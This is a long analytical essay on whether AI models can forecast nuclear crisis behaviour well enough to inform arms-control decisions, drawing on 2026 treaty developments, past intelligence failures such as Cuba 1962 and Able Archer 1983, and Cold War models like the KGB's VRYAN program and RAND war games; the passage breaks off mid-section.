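# Can AI systems model diplomacy and nuclear crisis behaviour well enough to support arms-control decisions?

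## Arms-control decisions and what a model of crisis behaviour would have to supply

Arms control covers agreements or mutual restraints that limit weapons, their spread or how states use them. The usual modern example is the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), which the American and Russian presidents signed in 2010. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, roughly those mounted on long-range missiles or assigned to bombers, and counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Two governments can also practise arms control without a treaty if each holds back new warheads as long as the other does.

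People who negotiate arms limits or manage crises between nuclear-armed states have to judge what another government will do. Researchers have tried for decades to build models that would help them. The question here is whether current AI systems can model how governments behave well enough to support arms-control decisions.

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect that its costs will exceed its gains. China's government says the purpose of its arsenal is to make other countries expect nuclear retaliation if they attack China with nuclear weapons. Because deterrence depends on what leaders expect, a model of it has to represent beliefs as well as missiles. Messmer, Cournoyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing nuclear weapons risk*, trace the theory to the early Cold War and to a "rational actor" who calmly considers every option and picks the one that best serves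 a fixed aim. Critics reply that leaders in a crisis have incomplete information and are under psychological strain.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, for example from threats to conventional force to nuclear use. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles. Both governments then took steps to prevent further escalation, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace institute's yearbook.

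Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems likely. If all of a country's missiles are in silos that an enemy could destroy in one strike, its leaders have a reason to fire early, and the enemy, knowing this, has a reason to fire even earlier. Putting missiles on submarines that the enemy cannot find weakens both reasons.

A wargame is an exercise in which players make decisions for opposing sides in an invented or historical conflict. One team might play the Russian leadership and another the American, while an umpire announces that a missile test has gone wrong and asks each team for its orders. A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and responds to written prompts with text. Given a description of the same failed test, it can write the orders a Russian president might give. Researchers have run whole simulated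 crises with models playing the leaders.

### Nuclear treaties in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing replaced it. In September 2025 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, had proposed that both countries keep to its central limits informally for one more year. Donald Trump at first called this a good idea, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States let the treaty lapse without a formal reply and that Trump asked for a new and improved treaty instead. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. Some mutual restraint may therefore have outlived the treaty, although the data exchange that let each side check the other did not.

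The wider system is also in trouble. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has 191 member states. Those without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers undertake to pursue disarmament. The treaty's 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without a consensus document, the third in a row to fail. The conference president went through four drafts, and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records what was removed, including references to a successor to New START and to keeping human control over nuclear weapons. A dispute over one paragraph about Iran still prevented agreement on the weakened text.

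Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the United States, Russia and China as three nuclear "peers" and doubts that anyone can adapt the two-party arms control of the Cold War to fit them. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that in January 2026 the United States had about 3,700 usable warheads, Russia 4,400 and China 620. Although China has far fewer warheads, it has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either of the others, and its arsenal is growing faster than any other country's. American officials can therefore cite accurate figures when they point to China's growth, as can Chinese officials when they point to its current size.

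On 19 November 2026 the three presidents met in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and did not mention negotiated cuts. As of December the United States was not negotiating arms control with either of the other two countries.

### The decisions at issue

A government has to decide which limits to offer. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who directs the Washington research and advocacy group, proposes that the five NPT nuclear powers freeze their forces at their present size and add no warheads to existing strategic missiles and bombers. The Trump administration instead wants a deal that covers Russia's short-range weapons and China's build-up as well.

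Either offer depends on what the other side would accept. A freeze would fix China at about a sixth of the American stockpile. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said in February that his country would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage", and that Russia and the United States must cut first. He also urged Washington to respond positively to the Russian proposal, which would have imposed no obligations on China. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether his refusal is final or an opening bargaining position, and knowing this matters more for designing an offer than knowing how many warheads each side has.

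An arms-control decision depends partly on whether the other side would comply. In *The next era of nuclear arms control*, Marco Rubio (2026), writing as US Secretary of State, recalls that the Cold War agreements required trust between adversaries who had little reason to believe one another, and relied on constant verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) expects planners to fall back on worst-case assumptions now that the data exchanges are gone. As inspection gets weaker, a forecast of the other side's conduct becomes more valuable but also harder to check.

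New weapons raise a different question, which is how they change behaviour once a crisis has begun. Russia's Oreshnik missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Russia has fired it at Ukraine with conventional warheads, but a government that saw one coming in a wider war would have to guess which kind it carried. China is building an early-warning system that, according to the Pentagon, can detect a missile launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. The system could make a crisis less dangerous, because Chinese leaders would have less reason to fear losing their missiles on the ground, but a false alarm at a bad moment could make it more dangerous. Which effect would be stronger depends on what the people in the command centre would do in the minutes they have, and that can't be predicted from the hardware alone.

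The smallest decisions, such as whether to use a hotline or postpone an exercise, may come up most often. NATO runs an annual nuclear exercise called Steadfast Noon, and China's missile forces practise rapid launches and periods of high alert. These drills are routine in a calm year. During a crisis, the other side may think a drill is preparation for an attack, so someone has to judge whether postponing it would look prudent or weak. Messmer and colleagues observe that nuclear policy ranges from decades of work on treaties to decisions under acute time pressure, and that neither extreme suits human judgement. A model that helps with the slow decisions may be useless for the fast ones, if only because nobody would have time to question its output.

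### Three uses of a model

What a model would have to supply depends on what the user wants it for. An American official considering Putin's one-year offer in the autumn of 2025, for example, could have asked a model for three quite different things.

*Exploring possibilities.* The official might have asked what could happen if the United States accepted, refused or stayed silent. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, told the Senate that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia might load its own missiles faster. A useful answer would have included that danger, as well as the situation Lavrov later announced, in which both sides showed restraint without an agreement. It might also have suggested a middle course, such as the six-month understanding that the two sides reportedly discussed in Abu Dhabi. None of this requires probabilities. An analyst can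 dismiss a far-fetched possibility in a few minutes, but omitting an important one is a serious failure.

*Predicting behaviour.* Now suppose the official had asked how likely Russia was to stay under 1,550 warheads for the full year if the United States accepted. The model would have to estimate that probability from Russia's record, its production capacity, Putin's aims and the course of the war in Ukraine. The United States did not accept, so nobody can learn whether the estimate was right. The same problem affects every forecast of how the other side would respond to an offer, because a government makes only one choice and sees only the response to that choice.

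Even forecasts about what did happen are hard to score. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia had about 1,596 strategic warheads on ballistic missiles in January 2026, when the cap of 1,550 was still in force. All their figures are approximate, and their estimate of Russia's whole stockpile is some 200 warheads below the one that the head of US Strategic Command gave Congress in March, so the excess is not evidence of a breach. But if the best public count cannot show whether Russia complied, it cannot show whether a forecast of compliance was accurate.

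*Recommending action.* To judge whether the United States should have accepted, a model needs the possible outcomes, their probabilities, and what each outcome is worth to the US government. In standard decision theory, the value of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its worth. As an invented example, suppose Russia stays within the limits with probability 0.8 if the United States accepts and 0.5 if it refuses, and a year of Russian restraint is worth 10 units. By accepting, the United States gives up the freedom to add warheads against China. If that freedom is worth 2 units, accepting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 and refusing is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the model should recommend accepting. If the freedom is worth 4 units, accepting is worth only 4, so the model should recommend refusing, even though the forecasts are the same.

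Real officials disagreed in this way about the worth of extending the old limits. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, objected that New START left out tactical weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for use in a regional war. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia has nearly 1,800 of them and the United States has 200. Someone who finds that gap intolerable will place little value on another year of the limits, even if Russia complies fully. Records of past crises don't contain the right value, so any model that makes recommendations has to use one supplied by its user or one built in without disclosure.

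Although the three requests are easy to distinguish in principle, a language model answers all of them in the same fluent prose. A user who starts by asking for possibilities can therefore end up with a recommendation without noticing the change.

### Five tests of "well enough"

A model's predictions should match what governments and leaders actually did, but there are few real cases to test them against. Messmer and colleagues count the small number of well-documented, unclassified cases among the main limits on their own work. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gets most of the attention because both sides have released papers on it, but it depended on two particular men and on arsenals unlike today's. Language models have also almost certainly read how that crisis ended, so they may "predict" it correctly from memory alone. Studies often use the choices of people in wargames instead. Those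 choices are a reasonable human baseline (the answers or actions of people given the same task), but players don't face the consequences of ordering a real strike, so matching their choices is weaker evidence than matching those of actual leaders.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the events to which it gives a 70 per cent chance will happen. Calibration can be checked for common events such as border clashes or missile tests, but barely for nuclear use. If one model puts the risk of nuclear use at 1 per cent per crisis and another puts it at 2 per cent, the chance of a hundred crises without nuclear use is 37 per cent under the first model and 13 per cent under the second. Such a record would be only weak evidence for the first model, and history does not contain a hundred well-documented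 nuclear crises. Calibration is also not enough. A model that always predicts the base rate, the frequency of an event before any evidence about the particular case, can be perfectly calibrated and still not help to distinguish a dangerous week from a quiet one.

A model's answers should also be stable when the facts stay the same. They should not vary widely from one run to the next, or depend on whether the user calls Putin's offer a one-year extension of limits or a one-year delay to American rearmament. Some variation helps when the user is exploring possibilities, but in a forecast it means that the stated probability partly reflects the wording of the question. Because a model that gives the same answer to everything would also be stable, a test should change the facts in some trials and only the framing in others.

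A model should also be compared with unaided experts, because governments already have analysts and a model is useful only if it leads to better decisions than they would make without it. It is possible to improve on the experts' judgement. Former officials told Messmer et al. that some people they had worked with held absolute beliefs in the strength of deterrence and in their own ability to control escalation. The same paper cites research by the analyst Michael Kofman on "anti-access and area denial", a concept that American analysts used to describe a Russian way of fighting which, on Kofman's account, did not exist. A model trained largely on English-language analysis could easily pick up the same mistake, and its output would then match the experts' views because both were wrong. Showing that a model sounds like an expert is therefore not enough. The useful experiment gives one group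 of experts the model, gives another group the same time and papers without it, and scores both groups against what actually happened in a real case.

Last, users should be able to notice a model's errors. Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), worries about commanders who receive a machine-written list of options under pressure, and about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence or one's own judgement should prompt doubt. Official promises that a human will make any launch decision do not remove these worries, because the human may be choosing from the machine's list. Being able to notice errors can matter more than having fewer of them. Suppose one system is right 95 times in 100 but its five errors read exactly like its correct answers, while another is right 85 times in 100 but an experienced diplomat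 would spot nearly all its errors. The second may well be safer to use when deciding whether to cancel an exercise tonight.

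## Intelligence estimates that missed nuclear crises

Intelligence analysts already forecast how other governments will behave in a crisis, and a model has to beat their record. Most of their well-documented forecasts are failures, because failures lead to inquiries that produce documents. An analyst who correctly predicts a quiet year leaves historians little to study. The famous cases therefore show how experts go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

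### Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began sending far more military equipment to Cuba. On 19 September the US intelligence agencies issued a joint forecast, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). The analysts judged that Moscow wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They thought it unlikely that Moscow would also send medium-range nuclear missiles, even less likely than that it would set up a submarine base. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

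*A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964) explains that the board Sherman Kent led had no report showing that missiles were on their way, so its analysts argued from precedent. Soviet leaders had been careful in earlier confrontations. The analysts reasoned that these leaders must have known how angry Americans already were about a communist Cuba, and that putting missiles there would be a large risk at poor odds. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight reports that pointed to offensive weapons, from more than a thousand made by observers on the island over six months. Kent thought that two or three of the eight should have made the analysts stop and think, but none of those had arrived by 19 September. Later reports met with scepticism, and an internal CIA review concluded that a publishing ban had prolonged that scepticism "until the eleventh hour".

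Kent argued that the misjudgement was Moscow's, because his analysts had predicted the American reaction correctly and the Soviet leaders had not. His defence has some merit, since a single surprise cannot show that a forecast of, say, 10 per cent was too low. But the estimate contained no percentage, so nobody can say how wrong it was. The analysts had also asked whether missiles in Cuba would be a sensible gamble, when they needed to know whether Soviet leaders might think so. Kent later wondered whether those leaders had seen weakness in American restraint over the Berlin Wall and after the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba.

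### Israel, 1973

Israel's military intelligence service had better sources in 1973 than the Americans had had in 1962, but it still failed to foresee that year's war. Its analysts worked from a theory, which Israelis came to call "the Concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could reach Israel's air bases, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. An agent close to the Egyptian leadership had supplied documents that supported the theory, and it was probably true for some time. In late 1972, however, President Anwar Sadat settled on a smaller war. He could fight it without weapons that could reach the air bases, because his army would cross the Suez Canal and stay under the cover of its own anti-aircraft missiles.

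By early October 1973, the Egyptian army was massed along the Suez Canal. Israeli military intelligence analysts explained this as an annual exercise and attributed the Syrian build-up to fear of an Israeli attack. Soviet advisers' families then left both countries in a hurry, which fitted neither explanation. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, still called war improbable on 5 October. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon. Later that month, when Soviet intervention seemed possible, the United States raised the alert level of its forces, including its nuclear forces.

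One reason for Zeira's confidence was that he had been right in May, when the Israeli army mobilised at great expense against a similar alarm and he said that no war was coming. That success made his theory harder to challenge in October, but it was weak evidence for the theory because Egypt had many possible reasons for not attacking that spring.

### Able Archer, 1983

In the autumn of 1983, relations between Washington and Moscow were about the worst they had been in twenty years. The United States was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Their official range of 1,800 kilometres was too short to reach Moscow, but Soviet planners put it at 2,500 and expected about eight minutes' warning of a strike on the capital. In early November NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the orders for using nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East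 Germany and Poland suspended normal flying for a week, moved nuclear weapons out of storage and put armed aircraft on 30-minute alert.

These details come from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review that the US government released in 2015. The Board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews.

According to *End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989), Leonard Perroots was intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe when he read, on the morning of 5 November, that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on alert three days earlier. If the order covered every regiment, at least 108 aircraft were standing armed. One squadron had asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight problem, so his analysts guessed that the crews were loading real weapons for the first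 time. His commander asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces. Perroots replied that the evidence did not justify it and that they should watch and wait.

Perroots later learned that the Soviet air army in Poland had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", according to a report of 2 December. In 1985 a defector from the KGB, the Soviet security service, revealed that analysts in Moscow had expected a Western attack to begin from an alert stage called State Orange. NATO forces were simulating State Orange on the day Perroots gave his advice. If American crews had started arming real aircraft, Soviet observers would have seen what their own analysts had told them to look for. The CIA staff's reply to him, *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots*, called the episode "worrisome" and warned that another officer in his position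 might recommend a precautionary alert.

Perroots wrote that he did not know what he would have advised if he had had all the information. The Board praised the outcome but called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". This casts doubt on the idea that machines will make crises safer by getting more data to commanders sooner. A system that delivered the December report on 5 November would have made the Soviet alert look more threatening, without explaining that the Soviets might be acting out of fear.

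In May and August 1984, the US agencies issued two estimates of what the Soviet behaviour had meant. In both, the analysts said they strongly believed that Soviet leaders saw no "genuine danger of imminent conflict". They interpreted Moscow's talk of war as propaganda against the new missiles. They argued that a government that feared attack would have alerted all its forces, but the Soviet government had alerted only selected air units.

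The Board found this reasoning weak. American intelligence had not seen a general Soviet alert since the Second World War, so its analysts had little idea what a cautious, partial one would look like. They had also counted units they knew nothing about as not being on alert. The May estimate expressed its judgment as "confident" while admitting that analysts had inadequate information about the leaders' state of mind and had not been able to study in detail how the Soviets interpreted recent NATO exercises.

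Some evidence suggested otherwise. In June 1984 the CIA's director, William Casey, sent President Reagan a list of Soviet measures that required real sacrifices. The army had stopped helping with the harvest, soldiers were serving longer terms and tractor factories were switching to tanks. A government that is only bluffing can use propaganda and has little reason to sacrifice grain. The August estimate still repeated the earlier judgement in almost the same words.

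The Board blamed two habits of thought in particular. *Mirror-imaging* is assuming that an adversary thinks as we do. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American nuclear strike because he knew the idea was preposterous, but the Soviets had no access to what he knew. *Single-outcome forecasting* is settling on one interpretation and explaining away whatever does not fit. The possibility that the Soviet fear was genuine appeared only deep in the text of the May estimate. In December 1983 a panel on earlier intelligence failures had warned against this habit and against letting early judgements colour later ones. As late as December 1987, analysts judged in an official estimate that the top Soviet leaders had not, on the whole, taken a surprise attack in peacetime seriously. In another estimate the following year, analysts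 accepted that high-level political concern had been real.

### Weighing a scenario by the cost of rejecting it

The Board proposed that on questions of national survival analysts should set out each major interpretation and give it two weights, one for the probability that it is correct and one for the harm to the United States if the government wrongly rejects it. The Board called this comparative risk assessment. It offered three interpretations of the Soviet behaviour but no figures, so the numbers below are invented.

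| Interpretation | Probability | Cost of wrongly rejecting it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda to stop the missiles | 0.60 | 5 | 3 |
| A Kremlin power struggle | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| Real fear of an American strike | 0.15 | 100 | 15 |

Real fear is the least likely of the three, but it is the most dangerous for the government to dismiss. The Board thought an analyst in 1984 could reasonably have ranked it last but should still have warned the president about it.

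We can use the same figures to compare precautions. Perroots suggested moving the exercise away from 7 November, a Soviet holiday on which grounded aircraft look normal. Suppose moving it does 2 units of harm but, if the fear is real, halves the harm of 100. The expected benefit is 50 times the probability that the fear is real, or 7.5 at a probability of 0.15. The move is worth making at any probability above 0.04. Now suppose cancelling the Pershing missiles does 20 units of harm but, if the fear is real, prevents 80. At 0.15 the expected benefit is only 12, so the government should move the exercise but go ahead with the missiles.

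The 1984 estimates were worded too vaguely for this sort of reasoning. "We believe strongly" could mean 90 per cent or 99 per cent. At 90 per cent, there is a 10 per cent chance that the fear is real, so moving the exercise has an expected benefit of 5, which outweighs the downside of 2. At 99 per cent, that chance falls to 1 per cent and the expected benefit to 0.5, so the exercise should stay where it is.

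The method's weakness is that its result depends mostly on the figure chosen for the harm. If the harm is 10,000 units instead of 100, rescheduling the exercise is justified at any probability above 0.04 per cent, and no analyst can tell 0.04 per cent from 0.4. Almost any frightening story would then justify a precaution. Kent raised a similar objection to "worst case" estimates in 1964, predicting that readers would either stop listening or take fright and choose a drastically wrong policy. The Board's method is better than a worst-case estimate because it keeps the probabilities, but they may stop mattering when the stakes are this high. Precautions can also be dangerous. The Board thought it unlikely that wrongly believing Soviet leaders were afraid would have raised the risk of war. That seems right if the response was only to reschedule the exercise, but less obviously so for a large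 concession, which might have taught Moscow that threats work.

### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack?

The Board concluded that the Soviets were "genuinely worried by Able Archer", though it could not say how deeply. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, uses archives from across the former Soviet bloc to argue that Soviet leaders never considered a NATO surprise attack or a pre-emptive strike of their own. East German officers knew the exercise's script beforehand and reported that its nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. A spy inside NATO headquarters found no sign of preparations for war. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met on 15 November, just after the exercise, and discussed only domestic business.

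The National Security Archive (2018), an American research institute that publishes declassified documents, disagrees. It points out that the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was governing from a hospital bed, so minutes of formal meetings would miss the important conversations. Eight days after the exercise, his defence minister wrote in *Pravda* that NATO manoeuvres were getting hard to distinguish from preparations for a real attack. Several senior officers later said they had never heard of Able Archer, but *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) notes that the Soviets knew the whole series of manoeuvres as Autumn Forge. Gordon Barrass, another sceptic, replies in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) that much of the alarming literature confuses those field manoeuvres with the command exercise that ended them.

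The two camps often rely on the same witnesses. Miles quotes Andropov telling the East German security minister in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. In the National Security Archive's translation, Andropov then adds, "Maybe I am wrong." Miles also cites Viktor Yesin, a Soviet missile general, who said his colleagues knew NATO was only holding an exercise. In the Archive's interview, Yesin then says that they could not fully exclude a real strike and that his forces went on combat alert.

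It seems likely, then, that no top Soviet leader expected an attack that week, but that some officials just below them could not rule one out. If so, the 1984 judgement that Soviet leaders saw no *imminent* danger was more accurate than the Board allowed. The Board's criticism of the method still holds, because the analysts had neither the Politburo minutes nor the East German reports and could not have known they were right.

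### Ukraine, 2022

The American and British warnings before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine are the clearest recent intelligence success. The Russian troops were visible on commercial satellite images. The two governments also had secret intelligence about the troops' purpose, and they published an unusual amount of it. In December 2021 American officials described a plan that involved up to 175,000 soldiers. In January the British government named a Ukrainian politician and said Moscow was considering him to head a puppet government. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade, and the invasion began six days later.

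France's analysts saw the same build-up but doubted that Russia would invade. Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later explained that they had expected Russia's losses from conquering Ukraine to be too great. Kent's board had reasoned similarly about Cuba. In both cases the move was a bad gamble, as the analysts thought, but the other side made it anyway.

American officials correctly predicted that Putin would invade Ukraine, but wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. The accuracy of a public warning is also hard to judge, because the warning can change the outcome. If the disclosures had persuaded Putin to hold back, the forecast would now look like a false alarm, as Israel's mobilisation of May 1973 did.

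### What a model would learn from these records

A language model trained on these records would be most likely to repeat the argument from precedent, because it learns to predict what usually comes next and Soviet leaders had usually been cautious. Given only the evidence available on 19 September 1962, a good model would probably also have rated Soviet missiles in Cuba as unlikely.

Mirror-imaging would probably carry over to a model as well, because much of the English-language record of 1983 comes from American and British officials. East German and Soviet files partly correct it, but they reached scholars years after the crisis, and a model that advises on China today has no equivalent files. The public record can also shrink. The National Security Archive (2025) reports that the State Department has republished its official history of the period without 15 pages on Able Archer, which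 had been public since 2021 and included Perroots's account.

AI should make it easier to avoid forecasting only one outcome. A user can ask a model for several interpretations with a probability for each, and software can multiply each probability by the harm at stake, although the government still has to supply the estimates of harm. A model has no reputation to protect, so it could reassess the evidence from scratch each day, provided that its input doesn't include the previous day's conclusion.

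A model's ability to read everything, which no single analyst can do, would also help less than it seems to. Kent said the reports from Cuba contained something to support or destroy almost any hypothesis, so a model that found the eight good ones would also have found many bad ones that looked just as good. A model also can't read reports that nobody collected, and unless its designers record which units nobody was watching, it will repeat the error of 1984 and treat missing information as a sign of calm.

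A model that already has information about how these cases ended cannot be tested fairly on them, and hindsight causes the same problem for people. In a 1989 memorandum to the CIA's director, officials credited the 1984 estimates with accounting for the deaths of three Soviet leaders, although the third died seven months after the last estimate. For 1983, there is no agreed answer against which to score a forecast. The outcome in 2022 is clear, but much of the intelligence behind the warnings is still secret. A test that gave a model only the public reports of January 2022 would therefore measure how well it forecasts without the evidence that the successful human forecast depended on.

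## Cold War computer models of the adversary

While American analysts were misreading the war scare of 1983, Soviet intelligence officers were using a KGB computer program, VRYAN, to help judge whether the United States would attack. VRYAN was an early attempt to express nuclear rivalry in explicit numbers. The RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, made two other attempts. Its staff designed a pair of rival war games in the 1950s and built automated versions of the Soviet and American leaderships in the 1980s.

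### VRYAN and the balance of power

The KGB developed a computer program in the mid-1970s called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Late in the decade the KGB reportedly told the Politburo that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a program. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board used secret reporting to work out how VRYAN operated, but never saw its input data.

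The program used about 40,000 weighted elements. Military and economic specialists reportedly based them on the factors the Soviet Union considered decisive in the Second World War. Some 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The software combined all this into a single score for Soviet power, with American power set at 100.

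The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at a score of 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. A passage in the review also mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the source of that claim is redacted. The Politburo reportedly received the results every month. Some KGB officers had expected the score to rise as Soviet technology improved, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45.

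A ratio like this can fall while Soviet forces are growing. If Soviet power grew by 2 per cent a year and American power by 5 per cent (both invented rates), an index starting at 60 would be 60 × (1.02/1.05)ⁿ after *n* years. It would reach 45 after about ten years and 40 after about fourteen. By the tenth year, Soviet power would have grown by 22 per cent. The calculation does not measure what American leaders intend to do.

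KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority, so every fall in the index looked like a sign that an attack was getting closer. But the index would also fall if the United States were getting richer without planning an attack. Suppose an analyst starts with a 1 per cent chance that American leaders are planning an attack, and thinks a reading of 45 has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if they are and an 80 per cent chance if they aren't. The reading should then raise the estimate only to (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.8), or about 1.1 per cent. There was also some historical evidence against the assumption, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949, although its arsenal was then small.

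The choice of elements was a further weakness of the index. Labour and raw materials matter in a long war like the one the Soviet Union fought against Germany, but they have little bearing on whether a nuclear first strike would succeed, which depends mainly on how many weapons would survive it. Soviet planners had reason to worry about survival, because only 15 to 18 per cent of their missile submarines were normally at sea and none of their long-range bombers stood ready for immediate take-off. The Board cites American simulations in which Soviet forces caught by surprise could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. That is still about 1,500 warheads, which would give any American president a very strong reason not to attack. A single index cannot show that the Soviet Union could be weak by its own military standards and still able to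 deter an attack.

The Board found no evidence that VRYAN was linked to Soviet operational plans or that the Politburo had based any contingency plan on its readings. It could not tell how much the readings influenced the Politburo's thinking, but it suspected they had some effect, because almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers and might have trusted a number that looked scientific. Officers at KGB headquarters already agreed that a much stronger United States might strike first, so the program may have reflected their fear more than it caused it.

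VRYAN was also the KGB's name for a worldwide search for signs of an attack. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, ordered the search in 1981. Officers abroad had to watch the flow of money and gold on Wall Street and the movement of jewellery and rare paintings. From February 1983 they had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. None of the London officers who worked on political reporting for the search believed that an attack was near, but two of them admitted that their station had sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow. It is not known whether reports like these entered the database, but if they did, the program was partly measuring Moscow's own anxiety.

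### The two Cold War Games at RAND

VRYAN's designers had to use judgement to choose the weights, but a reader of the monthly figure saw only the result. In the 1950s, social scientists at RAND made a similar complaint about a war game designed by their mathematician colleagues. They said the mathematicians had hidden human judgement in the definitions of the variables rather than removing it. The social scientists then designed their own game, and both groups called theirs the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs the two games from RAND's archives.

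The mathematicians hoped to test strategies scientifically, so they wanted fixed rules and reproducible results. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, compared the player to an "analogue computer" that receives stimuli and produces decisions. The players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, sponsor sabotage and fight with conventional or atomic weapons, and they could see one another's boards. In an early game, the American and Soviet players used some of their first moves to drop hydrogen bombs, and the player who ran an invented Middle East then occupied both countries. The final round covered about two simulated years and ended in atomic war.

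The social scientists played their game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Teams representing the American, Soviet and West European governments gave their written moves to referees, who could reject a move as infeasible or leak part of it to the other side. Another group played "Nature" and introduced events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of leaders. Three senior diplomats from the State Department joined the last round, which took up nearly all the players' time for a month. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any round. W. Phillips Davison, a RAND social scientist, later wrote that players felt a "crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious once they had to make the decisions.

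This contrast can't show that automation makes nuclear use more likely, although later papers cite it as evidence of what computers do to nuclear decisions. People made the decisions in both games, and the mathematicians used pegs and chips on a board. In 1954 their colleague Alexander Mood hoped that fast computers would one day make many minor decisions for the players in later games.

Emery blames the abstraction of the mathematicians' game, which reduced nuclear war to a table of percentage losses and left its players emotionally detached. The realism of the other game, Emery argues, made its players feel the consequences of their choices. Emery admits that it is "not certain why" the mathematicians' players used nuclear weapons so readily, and suggests that they may not have taken the game seriously or may have been testing its limits.

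The table of losses suggests another explanation. The first level of attack applied when the attacker had not yet been struck that year and the target had not been struck the year before. It destroyed 50 per cent of the target's capital, 30 per cent of its population and 30 per cent of its military strength. Otherwise the losses were 30, 15 and 15 per cent. (At a third level they were 60, 40 and 30 per cent in all cases.) At the first two levels, a player who struck first therefore did twice as much damage to the other side's population and forces as the victim could do in reply that year. These rules rewarded striking first, which is the opposite of crisis stability. A player who understood them might have opened with hydrogen bombs however vividly the game described the victims.

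The two games differed in other ways that could explain the result. The social scientists used regional specialists and diplomats, kept moves secret and let referees block them. They told the Soviet and European teams to do what they thought the real governments would do. Because no government had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, a team that followed this instruction would probably have avoided using one, regardless of how its members felt.

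Four rounds are also too few to prove much, especially as the first two lasted only a few days and were partly tests of the design. If realistic games had a one-in-four chance of going nuclear, all four would still stay non-nuclear about 32 per cent of the time. The social scientists' format spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the political scientist Reid Pauly later examined 26 political-military games from 1958 to 1972. Players used nuclear weapons in two of them. Realistic games therefore seem to produce restraint most of the time.

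Players in Pauly's sample mostly cited deterrence, practicality and reputation to explain their restraint, and rarely said that nuclear weapons were immoral. Emery thinks that moral intuitions influenced them anyway, but that the technical language of defence experts gave them no way to express those intuitions. That may be right, but players who feared only retaliation would have left much the same record.

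### The automated Ivans and Sams

In the 1980s, RAND's Strategy Assessment Center, which the Pentagon funded, built a war-game simulation in which a program could replace any of the teams. The Red Agent made the Soviet decisions, the Blue Agent made the American ones, and other programs decided for third countries and calculated the results of battles. An analyst could set a human American team against the Red Agent, which was useful because few people were qualified to play the Soviet leadership.

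*The Mark II Red and Blue Agent Control Systems* (Jones, LaCasse and LaCasse, 1983) describes an early version that compared the current situation with a library of invented ones, each with instructions attached. The program represented the current situation with up to 780 items, such as which countries were cooperating with Moscow and what types of weapon were in use. To find the closest match, it gave priority to where the fighting was and otherwise counted the items that differed.

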